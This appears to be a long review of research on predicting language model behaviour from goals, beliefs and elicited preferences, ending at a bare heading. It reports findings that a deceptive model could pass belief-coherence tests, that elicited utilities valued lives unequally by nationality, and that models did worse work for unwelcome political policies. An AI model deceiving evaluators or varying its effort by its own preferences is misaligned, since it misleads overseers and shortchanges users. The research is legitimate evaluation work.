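A meaningful MEG score for a language model requires a target outside the text, such as whether a program works. If the model's words were both the decisions and the target, the score would be meaningless. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions, since some utility function rewards exactly those actions.

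A poorly chosen target can still give a misleading score. If a coding agent aims to pass the tests but the evaluator records only whether the program works, the score may be low even though the agent pursues its goal effectively. When instructions vary between tasks, the target must also include the instruction. Otherwise, an agent that repairs or deletes programs as instructed would seem to have no consistent goal.

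The calculation also requires running other policies in the same environment, which is a harder problem. A transcript of the coding agent's actions is not enough, because the forecast depends on what would have happened if the agent had used other commands. Testers can copy a software project and try other commands, but there are far too many to try them all. They could limit the agent to a few options, such as running the tests, editing a file or reporting back, but the score would then apply only to that simplified task.

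MEG also covers only the situations the system meets during the test, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first steps lead them to different parts of the environment. Lack of skill also lowers the score, even if an agent is trying as hard as it can. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for skill by comparing an agent's behaviour with the best that its measured capabilities would allow.

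Even where the calculation is possible, MEG compares the goal only with chance. A table with two entries could record that the mouse goes left 80% of the time when the cheese is on the left, and right 80% of the time when it is on the right. The table and the goal both beat guessing by 0.19 nats, so the goal predicts the mouse no better than the table does. A coding agent could likewise get a high score for the goal of producing a working program, even if a record of its habits would predict its behaviour equally well.

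An intervention like those in *Discovering Agents* would tell the two predictors apart. Suppose a device moves the cheese to the other side as soon as the mouse sets off, whichever way it goes. The mouse now gets the cheese only by setting off away from it, and after some practice, a mouse that wants cheese does so 80% of the time. A goal-based predictor that takes the device into account still has an average loss of 0.50 nats. The old table gives a probability of only 0.2 to what the mouse now usually does, so its average loss is 1.33 nats, almost twice that of guessing. If the mouse kept setting off towards the cheese 80% of the time, the two losses would be swapped. The researchers suggest calculating MEG under interventions but leave this to future work.

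### Whether there is anything objective to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such method can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections involve odd cases. In a maze without cheese, every route is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse looking for cheese behaves no differently from one wandering at random. Similarly, if every route leads into a black hole, nobody can tell whether the mouse wanted to go there.

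MEG is zero in both cases. Rajcic and Søgaard respond that no behaviour could have scored higher in the empty maze, so the zero does not show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. They are right, and testing that interest would require putting cheese in the maze. But *Measuring Goal-Directedness* already treats the score as a measure of the evidence for goals that a set of variables provides, and says that a system may have goals even when those variables provide no evidence of them.

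Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it or to stop being hungry. It may want to eat now or to secure the cheese for later. Each description suggests a different utility function, and for a language model agent the possibilities are much harder to list. Somebody has to choose which descriptions to test, because the behaviour alone doesn't determine them.

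They also point out that MEG treats everything outside the agent as an environment with fixed rules. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese, each mouse's best move depends on the other's policy. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. Game theory has tools for such cases, and *Discovering Agents* allows policies to influence each other, but the calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. The problem already arises with coding agents that work in teams or negotiate with users. MEG is most useful when the other parties' behaviour is stable and the tester can simulate it.

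Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a modelling framework fits a system, not a property of the system alone. They would rather simulate many interacting agents and observe how goal-directed behaviour arises, without specifying any goals first. They admit that people may come to use these agents in ways the simulations did not cover. Predicting how the agents would behave in those uses would still require a rule for extrapolating from the simulations, and a goal is one candidate.

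The best reply to these critics, which they describe and largely accept themselves, is that the measures are useful heuristics as long as researchers state their assumptions. Treating the measures as heuristics loses little for prediction. A forecaster needs to decide whether the mouse wants this cheese or any cheese only when an experimenter swaps one piece for another, because only then do the two descriptions predict different behaviour. The objection is a bigger problem for anyone who quotes a single number as a model's degree of goal-directedness without saying which goals, variables and situations it refers to.

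### Looking for goals inside the network

Goals might also leave traces in a network's internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines a search for these traces with tests of behaviour. In an earlier attempt, Xu and Rivera trained a classifier on Llama 2. They based it on their ratio of how likely a policy is to arise from pursuing a random reward function to how likely it is to arise from random choice.

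If a classifier trained on equal numbers of both kinds of policy gives a probability c that a policy came from pursuing a reward, the ratio is c / (1 − c) by Bayes' rule. For example, when c is 0.8, the ratio is 4.

Another version of the ratio uses sparse reward functions, which give rewards in only a few states or for only a few moves. Xu and Rivera reason that a policy has to plan further ahead to do well on these. For Llama 2, they replaced sparse rewards with feedback on only some of an answer's tokens. The classifier's estimates for models trained with feedback on ten random tokens fell between those for models trained with feedback on one token and on every token, as expected if the classifier had picked up a real difference in training.

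But the analogy between sparse rewards and sparse feedback is weak. In a maze, a policy trained on a distant reward has to account for the effects of its actions many moves ahead. In the Llama experiment, all the models learned to match the next token of a given answer. The models with sparse feedback had fewer tokens to learn from, which doesn't require planning. The classifier may therefore detect only how much feedback a model received, and nothing about goals.

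Rajcic and Søgaard object more generally that different networks can pursue the same goal through quite different internal processes. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This suggests that goals may be hard to find, but it doesn't refute the Llama result. Xu and Rivera's classifier used activations, the network's internal activity as it processes text, and networks with very different weights can have similar activations. Its task was also easier, because it compared modified copies of a single model.

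Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that reliably finds cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. Someone reading its brain would say it wants yellow things, while someone watching it in its usual maze would say it wants cheese. Putting a yellow sponge in the maze would show which description better predicts the mouse's behaviour.

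## Testing whether one belief predicts many answers

A forecaster can't predict behaviour from a goal without also assuming beliefs. For example, a mouse that wants cheese will walk past it if it believes the cheese is somewhere else. Choices in a single situation aren't enough to separate the effects of goals from those of beliefs, as the coding agent's decision to run the tests showed.

One way around this is to state the goal in the prompt and vary it while keeping the evidence the same. If the system has a belief about the evidence, its answers should all fit one degree of belief, whatever penalties and rewards the prompt gives. Smolin and Wilder (2026) test this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They ask a language model 16 questions about one uncertain fact, infer a single number from some of the answers, and use that number to predict the others.

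### Sixteen questions about one fact

The test covers three domains, with 500 cases each. In the first, the language model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey, including age, smoking and high blood pressure, and the uncertain fact is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to identify the secret werewolves among them, and the fact is whether one named player is a werewolf. In the third, it reads about two versions of a social science experiment, and the fact is whether the first produced a higher average response than the second.

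The model gets each of the 16 questions in a separate prompt. Three are about how likely the fact is. The model answers one with a probability, one with a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one by choosing between five ranges of probability. Another question calls for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve also call for a decision but specify what is at stake, using three framings with four versions each.

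The three framings imply the same threshold for someone who cares only about average gains and losses. Let p be the probability that the patient has kidney disease. In the first framing, the prompt tells the model to screen the patient if p is at least 33.3%. In the second, it offers a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. The average gain is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, which is positive when p is above one third. In the third, a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, the average loss is 2p without screening and 1 − p with it, so screening is better when p is above one third. In general, the threshold is 1/(r + 1) for a bet that gains r points or loses one, or when a missed case is r times as bad as a false alarm.

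### From a hidden number to an answer

Smolin and Wilder's predictor supposes that the language model has a degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, about each case. For a yes-or-no question j, it gives

logit P(yes to question j) = α_j + β_j × logit(z), with β_j above zero

where logit(z) is ln(z / (1 − z)), the logarithm of the odds. The number α_j sets how readily the model says yes to this question. β_j does the same job as β in noisy-optimal choice, but this rule uses the log-odds of the belief in place of expected utility. A yes and a no are equally likely when logit(z) = −α_j / β_j, so the fitted numbers reveal how strong a belief the model needs before it will act.

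For the question that asks for a probability, the predictor assumes that the answer varies randomly around z:

stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ)

This distribution lies between 0 and 1 and can be bell-like or skewed. Its mean is z, which puts z on the probability scale, and a higher φ means less scatter. Answers to the two rating questions follow a formula like the one for decisions, but with several cut-offs instead of one.

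Without these restrictions, a single real number could encode any behaviour. Each of the first 16 decimal digits of z could record the answer to one question, and the rule for each question could look up its digit. Such a number would reproduce every answer but have nothing to do with kidney disease. Requiring β_j to be positive prevents this, because a higher z must then make a yes more likely on each question. The predictor also treats the 16 answers as independent once z is known, so it would miss any other tendency that linked a language model's answers, such as a liking for bets that was present in some cases and absent in others.

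Smolin and Wilder fit α_j, β_j and φ on about 64% of the cases, use another 16% to decide when to stop fitting, and test on the remaining 20%. For each test case, they use some of the language model's answers to work out which values of z are plausible, then average over those values to predict the rest. They predict the thirteen decisions from the answers to the three probability questions, and vice versa. The predictor is given only the language model's other answers, not the patient's profile.

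### Results for strong and weak models

The test included nine language models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. For the highly capable ones, the predictor's concordance, the share of pairs of cases it ranked in the right order, was about 0.8 to 0.95. This counts only pairs of cases that the language model answered differently, so guessing would score 0.5. The predictor also accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in these models' answers, measured by squared error. It did much worse on weaker models.

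These results still rely on examples of every question, since each has its own α_j and β_j. A harder test uses the same two numbers for all the decisions that specify what is at stake:

logit P(yes) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here τ is the threshold that the instructions imply. Suppose α = 0 and β = 4, and the language model's degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease is 0.2. The forecasts are then:

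| Instructed threshold | Equivalent bet | Equivalent cost of a missed case | Forecast chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | Gain 2 or lose 1 | 2 false alarms | 6% |
| 20% | Gain 4 or lose 1 | 4 false alarms | 50% |
| 10% | Gain 9 or lose 1 | 9 false alarms | 96% |
| 5% | Gain 19 or lose 1 | 19 false alarms | 99.8% |

Because α and β are no longer specific to particular questions, the predictor can forecast answers to a framing it was not fitted on. Smolin and Wilder fitted it on two framings and tested it on the third, then did the same with domains, and finally tested it on a new framing and a new domain together. For the most capable models, concordance stayed close to 1, and the predictor accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variation. It did worse when it inferred beliefs from the three probability questions and Werewolf was the new domain. For weaker models, predictions were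 much less accurate in new settings.

This transfer is the paper's best evidence that belief is a useful idea. The belief predictor can be applied to a new framing once we know the threshold that framing implies, while a table of the model's answers to each question would have no entry for it.

A forecaster may not need 15 answers to find z. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the above-chance predictive power of all the other answers combined. It was a poorer summary for weak models, whose other answers were also less related to one another.

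Weak models also showed framing effects. Smolin and Wilder calculated the degree of belief at which each model switched from no to yes, and the strongest model came closest to the instructed thresholds. Weaker models had different thresholds for instructions that should have been equivalent, and they often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain the caution about bets. Other studies reverse this reasoning and infer from a model's medical choices how heavily it weighs each kind of mistake.

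In the main test, a framing effect barely reduces the predictor's performance, because the predictor can fit a separate α_j for each question. A language model could therefore ignore the stated costs and still get a high concordance if it was more willing to screen the patients it thought more likely to be ill. Smolin and Wilder conclude that even some weaker models have degrees of belief but don't reliably turn them into the right number or decision. The test that uses the same α and β across framings is stricter.

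### What the belief had to beat

To measure how much variation a belief explains, Smolin and Wilder compare its predictions with each question's average answer over the test cases. This base-rate baseline has a slight advantage, since a forecaster would not know those averages in advance. A predictor that beats it by a wide margin can distinguish between cases.

They also tried two more flexible versions of their predictor. One replaced the straight line relating logit(z) to the logit of a yes with a curve that could bend at several points but always rose. The other gave each case two hidden numbers instead of one. The second number could have captured, for example, a reluctance to screen certain patients that was unrelated to how likely they were to be ill. Neither version gave a detectable general improvement in prediction across the 27 combinations of model and domain.

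This supports the belief predictor, because the extra freedom would have helped if the answers had followed a richer pattern that these versions could express. But all 16 questions concern the same fact, so a second number could add little to the predictions. Mixing questions about the patient's kidneys, heart and willingness to attend a clinic would be a harder test of how many beliefs are needed.

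Smolin and Wilder did not test a next-token account. No predictor in the main analysis or the supplement estimates which answers are probable as text, and none uses the content of the case. They suggest that transfer to new domains and framings goes beyond what a typical supervised predictor could offer, but they did not run one for comparison. Their results therefore show that one number summarises a capable model's answers well, but leave open whether a predictor without beliefs would do as well.

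A simple alternative is to predict each decision from the facts in the patient's profile. Freedman and Toni (2026) used a method like this in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. They had language models choose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. They then fitted a logistic regression, which gives each attribute a weight and adds up the weighted differences between the options. It correctly predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on new pairs of options.

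Freedman and Toni take this as evidence of "superficial belief", a stable pattern in behaviour that resembles having priorities. The same regression is also a device in the sense of *Agents and Devices*, because it maps what the model reads directly to what it does. The models had only partial access to this pattern, since the attribute they named as most important had the greatest influence in the regression 61% of the time.

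A next-token account could also explain why one model's answers agree with each other. If training texts describe elderly patients with high blood pressure as likely to have kidney disease, many of those texts will also recommend screening them. A model that imitated these texts would give matching answers about disease and screening, even if it worked out each answer separately. To distinguish this from a belief, one could add to a high-risk patient's profile that a reliable test has just ruled out kidney disease. A predictor based on the usual associations of age and blood pressure would still predict that the model recommends screening, while the belief predictor would predict that every answer changes together. A strong language model used as the rival predictor would probably predict this change too, as with the warning about the folder of test data.

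### When decisions contain more than the stated belief

The restrictions on Smolin and Wilder's predictor come from an earlier paper, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which worked out what must be true if the probability a model states is the belief behind its decisions. The first condition is that the stated probability must contain everything the model's decisions reveal about the facts. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only some of them with it. If the diagnosed patients turn out to have the disease more often than the others, the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out.

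The second condition is that decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. With two possible actions, one must become steadily more likely. With three, such as diagnosing, ruling out and deferring, the model must move towards actions that are relatively more valuable if the patient is ill.

Neither condition requires the tester to know the model's utility function or to assume that the model always picks the best action. The conditions hold for a broad class of roughly rational agents, including noisy-optimal choosers. But the utility must depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. If it could also depend on the rest of the profile, any behaviour would fit some utility function, whether or not the model had beliefs about illness.

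Yamin and colleagues tested four models on four medical tasks, using 200 cases per task and asking for beliefs and decisions in separate conversations. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition, by widely varying amounts. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by about 15% for Llama 4 Scout. On the second condition, decisions moved strictly with beliefs in nine combinations, were consistent with a weaker version of the rule in six, and broke it in one. Smolin and Wilder used a different measure, with z instead of the stated probability, and found only small failures of the first condition in capable models.

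The second test is needed because a model that picked its actions and stated probabilities at random would pass the first. Yamin and colleagues prove that a model that passes both tests behaves, on the cases tested, just like some roughly rational agent that holds the stated belief. They also point out that a sufficiently sophisticated liar could pass both. This matters for prediction only if the liar would behave differently on other cases.

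### Bets against one's own beliefs

Other experiments found much larger gaps between belief and action, especially in older or smaller models. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the probabilities of events on a prediction market. They then showed the models the market's odds and asked them to bet to maximise a stated utility.

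This experiment included real baselines, and the models' stated beliefs often predicted the bets worse than the baselines did. With logarithmic utility, the best bets for most models' stated beliefs were further, on average, from the models' actual bets than from two simple alternatives: betting nothing, and betting as if every event had a 50% chance. No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its belief favoured, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side more than half the time.

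Seeing the market's odds may have changed the models' beliefs, since a sensible forecaster who respects the market would move some way towards its price. But that should make the bets smaller, not reverse them. The models were also fairly consistent in which side they backed when the utility function changed, so their bets were somewhat predictable, though not from their stated probabilities.

Some of the researchers behind the medical tests later studied small models that can run on local hardware. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six of these models cases from 20 datasets. They kept the evidence in each case the same but varied the costs and used eight equivalent framings. In one case, a student had failed every course so far. Needless support would cost 100 and failing to prevent a dropout would cost 1,000, so the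 model should offer support if it puts the chance of dropping out above 100/1,100, or about 9%.

When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated in the same reply. Mentioning the costs also changed the stated probabilities by about 0.16 to 0.24 after allowing for random variation, although the costs are not evidence of whether a student will drop out. Reasoning first reduced the share of contradictory decisions to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models.

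Further training on examples of the right procedure helped every model that answered without reasoning. The improvement carried over well to new subjects, but when the training examples left out a whole class of framings, 16% to 43% of decisions still contradicted the stated belief. Predicting a model's decision from its beliefs therefore requires knowing how the decision will be framed, as well as what the model believes about the facts.

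Wording can greatly change a model's answers even when the logic stays the same. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) presented 82 models with two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem in which individual and group interests conflict. Models chose the second option in 4.3% of answers to one version and 68.8% of answers to the other. Part of this difference could reflect beliefs about the other voters, because wording that stresses personal risk may also suggest that others will avoid risk. The study's scores alone are not enough to distinguish the effect of such beliefs from a direct response to the wording.

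### Probabilities that do not add up

A model's stated probabilities can also contradict one another. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure this inconsistency by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two ranges that a stock's return might fall in. It gave 0.8167 to the two ranges combined, although the separate probabilities add up to 0.7833. A gambler who bet a third of a unit on each separate range and a third against the combined one would make about 0.011 units whatever the return was.

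Across 15 models, the guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from about 0.002 to 0.199. Accuracy varied far less, although the more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold. Coherence alone is weak evidence that a belief is sensible, since a model that was certain every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent.

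Incoherence makes a model's stated beliefs a poor guide to its unstated ones, which is the main problem it poses for someone predicting the model's behaviour. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a news source being careful, and a probability of 0.9 to a report being true if the source is careful and 0.4 if it is careless. A forecaster can calculate that the model should give the report a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. If the model gives 0.85 when asked directly, the calculation has failed to predict its answer.

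In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) ran this kind of check on seven recent models. On average, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were within two percentage points of the figures calculated from their other answers. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger gaps that persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

Rewording the questions helps distinguish random inconsistencies from persistent ones, which look alike in a single trial. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but GLM's answers mostly scattered around consistent values, so averaging several of them would remove much of the error. Gemini's inconsistencies tended to persist across rewordings and were largely specific to particular questions, so a forecaster could not correct them by adding a fixed amount to every answer. The gaps were close to zero when the prompt supplied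 every number for a simple calculation, and much larger when a claim combined several parts that the model had to judge from verbal evidence.

The results also depend on which rule of probability a test checks and how researchers obtain the model's probabilities. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never rated two things happening together as more probable than one of them alone, but its probabilities moved the wrong way in about 29% of comparisons between a smaller and a larger dose of some cause. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the probabilities Qwen3.8-27B gave to a statement and its negation were further from adding up to one when researchers took them from its first output token (a violation of 0.293) than when the model stated them in words (0.122). In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025), Zhu, Yan and Griffiths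 recovered probabilities from models' internal representations that were more coherent than those the models reported.

Beliefs should also change in the right way when evidence arrives. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models came closer to the changes that Bayes' theorem requires. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) found that the result depends on how the model is asked. Some methods produced nearly Bayesian changes, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb, which often gave better results on the task. This is probably because the models' probabilities for the evidence were wrong, and applying Bayes' theorem exactly carried those errors into the updated beliefs. A forecaster who assumed perfect Bayesian updating would therefore mispredict a model in the cases where its rule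 of thumb worked better.

None of this refutes Smolin and Wilder's result. Their predictor allows for noise and for fitted thresholds that differ from the instructed ones, and people's beliefs are incoherent in many of the same ways. A belief can predict a model's decisions about one fact quite well even if the model's beliefs about related facts don't fit together. But the result doesn't justify inferring a whole network of beliefs from a few stated ones, which is how people usually explain each other's behaviour.

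### Whose belief it is

A language model may hold thousands of conversations at once, all starting from the same weights but containing different text. A forecaster who wants to predict what "the model" will do from what it believes first has to decide which of its answers reveal the same belief.

Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had each model write five separate pieces of reasoning about the uncertain fact, without asking it to settle on a number. They then asked for a probability five times after each piece. Answers that followed the same piece of reasoning were more alike than answers that followed different pieces. Which piece an answer followed typically explained about half of the variation in the probabilities for a single case.

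In a second experiment, they asked all 16 questions after each of 20 pieces of reasoning. Answers given after one piece usually helped to predict answers given after another, so separate runs of a model share something like a belief. Answers from the same run were generally better predictors, sometimes much better. A next-token account would also predict this, since the answers in one run all continue the same written argument. Whichever account is right, someone who wants to predict a particular run should question that run if possible, or otherwise a copy of it with the same text.

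Philosophers disagree about which thing would have a language model's beliefs. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes several candidates, including the model as an abstract function, a particular piece of hardware, and the model as it runs in a single conversation. Hardware is an awkward choice, because one chip can process many conversations at once and one conversation can move between data centres. The abstract model behaves so differently in different contexts that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman doubt any one set of beliefs and desires could predict it adequately (reported in Beckmann and Butlin, 2026). Smolin and Wilder's results give less reason for doubt, since different runs agreed well enough for one to help predict another, at least on the same case.

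Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, assigns what he calls quasi-beliefs to a thread of conversation. On his view, the same individual can continue even if the company's software switches models halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin prefer to say that a new individual takes over, because a model carries much richer information from one token to the next than the written transcript contains. They also take seriously the idea that beliefs belong to a persona, a character that the model adopts.

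A tester could apply Smolin and Wilder's method to some of these proposals. They could infer a belief from answers given before a switch of models and see how well it predicts the answers given afterwards. They could also compare a single persona across many conversations with several personas in one conversation. Finding the best predictor would show which answers a forecaster can safely pool, but only an interpretationist would take it to settle who the believer is.

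Answers pooled from one conversation may not be independent evidence of a belief, because the model can read its earlier answers and make the next one fit. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue, but that beliefs stated in different conversations often broke basic rules of probability. That coherence within a dialogue may come from the transcript, so testers who want independent evidence have to ask each question in a fresh copy of the conversation.

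## Testing whether elicited preferences predict conduct

Predicting what a model will do from its beliefs also requires knowing its preferences. Researchers commonly elicit these by asking the model which outcome it prefers in each of many pairs, then fitting a utility function to its answers. They can test the fitted utilities on held-out pairs, but this test is easy to pass because the held-out questions are so similar to the ones used for fitting. A harder test is whether the same utilities predict other kinds of behaviour, such as the advice the model gives or how well it writes.

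Economists face the same problem with people. Someone may say in a survey that they would pay extra for green electricity and then never do so. Economists therefore distinguish stated preferences from revealed preferences, which they infer from what people choose when the choice has consequences.

### Fitting a utility function to paired choices

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) elicited preferences from 23 language models using a list of 500 possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each prompt presented two of these states as options A and B and asked the model to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

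They assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean, following a bell curve. If outcome x has mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the means are 1.0 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.32. The formula then gives Φ(0.8 / 0.8) = Φ(1), so the model should prefer x about 84% of the time. This is close to noisy-optimal choice, except that each outcome has its own amount of noise. Fitting means finding the means and variances that make the observed answers most probable. There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so the researchers didn't ask about them all and instead chose the pairs likely to be most informative.

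The forecasts depend only on differences between the means, so a negative utility doesn't imply that the model would prefer the outcome not to happen. The model may simply prefer the other outcomes on the list.

The formula can fit well only if the answers are fairly consistent. No utility function can match all three choices of a model that prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues found that such cycles were rarer in larger models, and made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices more accurately as models grew. Larger models tended to value a gamble at close to the average utility of its possible results. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

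Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models in a meaningful sense, and that the answers did not merely reflect biases in the training data. As a first attempt at predicting another kind of behaviour, they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum, and checked whether it named the one with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so over 60% of the time. These questions avoid the two-letter format, but the model is still only stating a preference, and a forecaster might also predict its answers well by always guessing the most famous painting.

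A model would also answer consistently if it had learned from text which outcomes people consider better. People write that saving more lives is better than saving fewer, and a model that reproduced this judgement would rank the outcomes consistently whether or not it wanted any of them. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resembled one another, and suggested overlapping training data as the cause. One model's utilities can therefore serve as a baseline for predicting another model's choices. If they predict those choices as well as the second model's own utilities do, fitting the utilities separately has revealed little about what either model in particular wants. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) uses a related check, comparing predictions of utilities from a model's internal activations with predictions from the text of the options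 alone.

The order in which a model ranks options is more trustworthy than the fitted sizes of the differences between them. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models ranked the investments consistently and rejected those that were worse in both respects. But moving an option within the list, or adding a third option that nobody should want, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another.

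### Offering models what they prefer

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do better work when it would bring about an outcome they prefer. They fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, in four domains. Three domains concerned saving the lives of people of different religions, people from different countries, and animals of different species. The fourth concerned political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of choices between held-out pairs on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and domain.

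That accuracy was highest for religions, at 98.6%. In this category, every model's three favourite outcomes saved 1,000 people and its three least favourite saved one, so a forecaster who knew only that more lives are better would have predicted many of the choices. But the rankings also contained preferences that developers presumably did not intend. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, reports that the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa well above people from Western Europe.

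In the main experiment, the models wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and translated passages from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. In one example, the model was asked to argue that cities should replace street parking with bike lanes, and the sponsor would pay to save 60 giant pandas if the essay won. A matching prompt was identical except that the outcome came from the bottom third of that model's ranking instead of the top third. Three other language models then judged which text was better, without knowing the promised outcomes. They saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

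Of the 8,400 pairs, 3,865 had a winner. If the models had worked harder for outcomes they preferred, the texts written for those outcomes should have won clearly more than half the time. On average they won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

Zhou and Ackerman ran three other comparisons to check whether their method could have detected an advantage. The table gives the win percentage of the side named first in each row.

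| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred | 50.2 | 53.8 | 52.7 | 47.9 | 51.2 |
| Plea for effort against none | 84.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 61.8 | 76.8 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 74.4 | 60.8 | 55.1 | 54.4 | 61.2 |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.8 | 29.9 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 40.5 |

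Without the plea for effort, the result for preferred outcomes would be hard to interpret, because the models might already have been writing as well as they could, or the judges might have been unable to tell good work from better. The plea reliably improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations, which rules out both explanations for most of the experiment. It also changed measurable features of the texts. For example, it made incident reports about 66 words longer, while reports for preferred and less preferred outcomes differed by under two words.

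Telling a model that it was a world-class writer instead of a skilled one had a smaller effect, which was reliable in ten combinations, so the experiment could detect the influence of a few words that didn't ask for more effort. The researchers included harmful outcomes, such as funding research into biological weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups, to test whether a promised outcome could affect the writing at all. After they removed outright refusals, the texts written for harmful outcomes lost more often than they won, so the models were not ignoring the sentence about the sponsor.

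Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the preferred outcomes were attractive enough to affect the models' work. A larger gap in utility between the two outcomes did not reliably increase the preferred side's share of wins, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays made no difference either. Preferred outcomes also gave no advantage on standard tests of mathematics and programming, but this is weak evidence, because Zhou and Ackerman report that pleading with the models to try harder did not improve scores on such tests.

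### A forecast based on cues

The same results suggest an alternative to the explanation based on fitted utilities, which is that the model follows cues in the prompt. On this account, a model writes better when the prompt contains words that usually accompany good writing, or that training has linked to it, such as a plea for effort or the phrase "world-class". It writes worse when the prompt contains words linked to refusing, such as a mention of biological weapons. The account predicts no difference in writing quality between preferred and less preferred outcomes, because whether a competition entry saves pandas or cockroaches has little to do with how well people write about bike lanes.

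Log loss shows how much this matters. Suppose a forecaster expected a preferred outcome to help as much as a plea for effort, and so gave the preferred side a 76.8% chance of winning each comparison. If that side wins 51.2% of them, the forecast has an average log loss of 1.22 bits per comparison, compared with 1 bit for giving each side an even chance. A more cautious forecast of 60% still does slightly worse than even chances, at 1.02 bits. The cue-following account therefore predicts better here than the utilities, even though the utilities predicted paired choices very accurately.

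This isn't yet a fair comparison, because it is easy to list the right cues after seeing what worked. A fair comparison would require predicting the effect of each new cue before testing it.

The harmful outcomes also fit a goal-based explanation, since models that wanted to avoid causing harm would be expected to write badly for a sponsor of biological weapons. The post describes a similar pattern in the main experiment, where the preferred side won 57.3% of the time among the pairs with the largest gaps in utility. This effect came entirely from the political policies and appeared to reflect worse work for unwelcome policies, not better work for welcome ones. The experiment is therefore evidence against using the full ranking of outcomes to predict effort, but it is consistent with the simpler claim that these models want to avoid contributing to a few things they consider harmful.

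### Advice, refusals and reading questions

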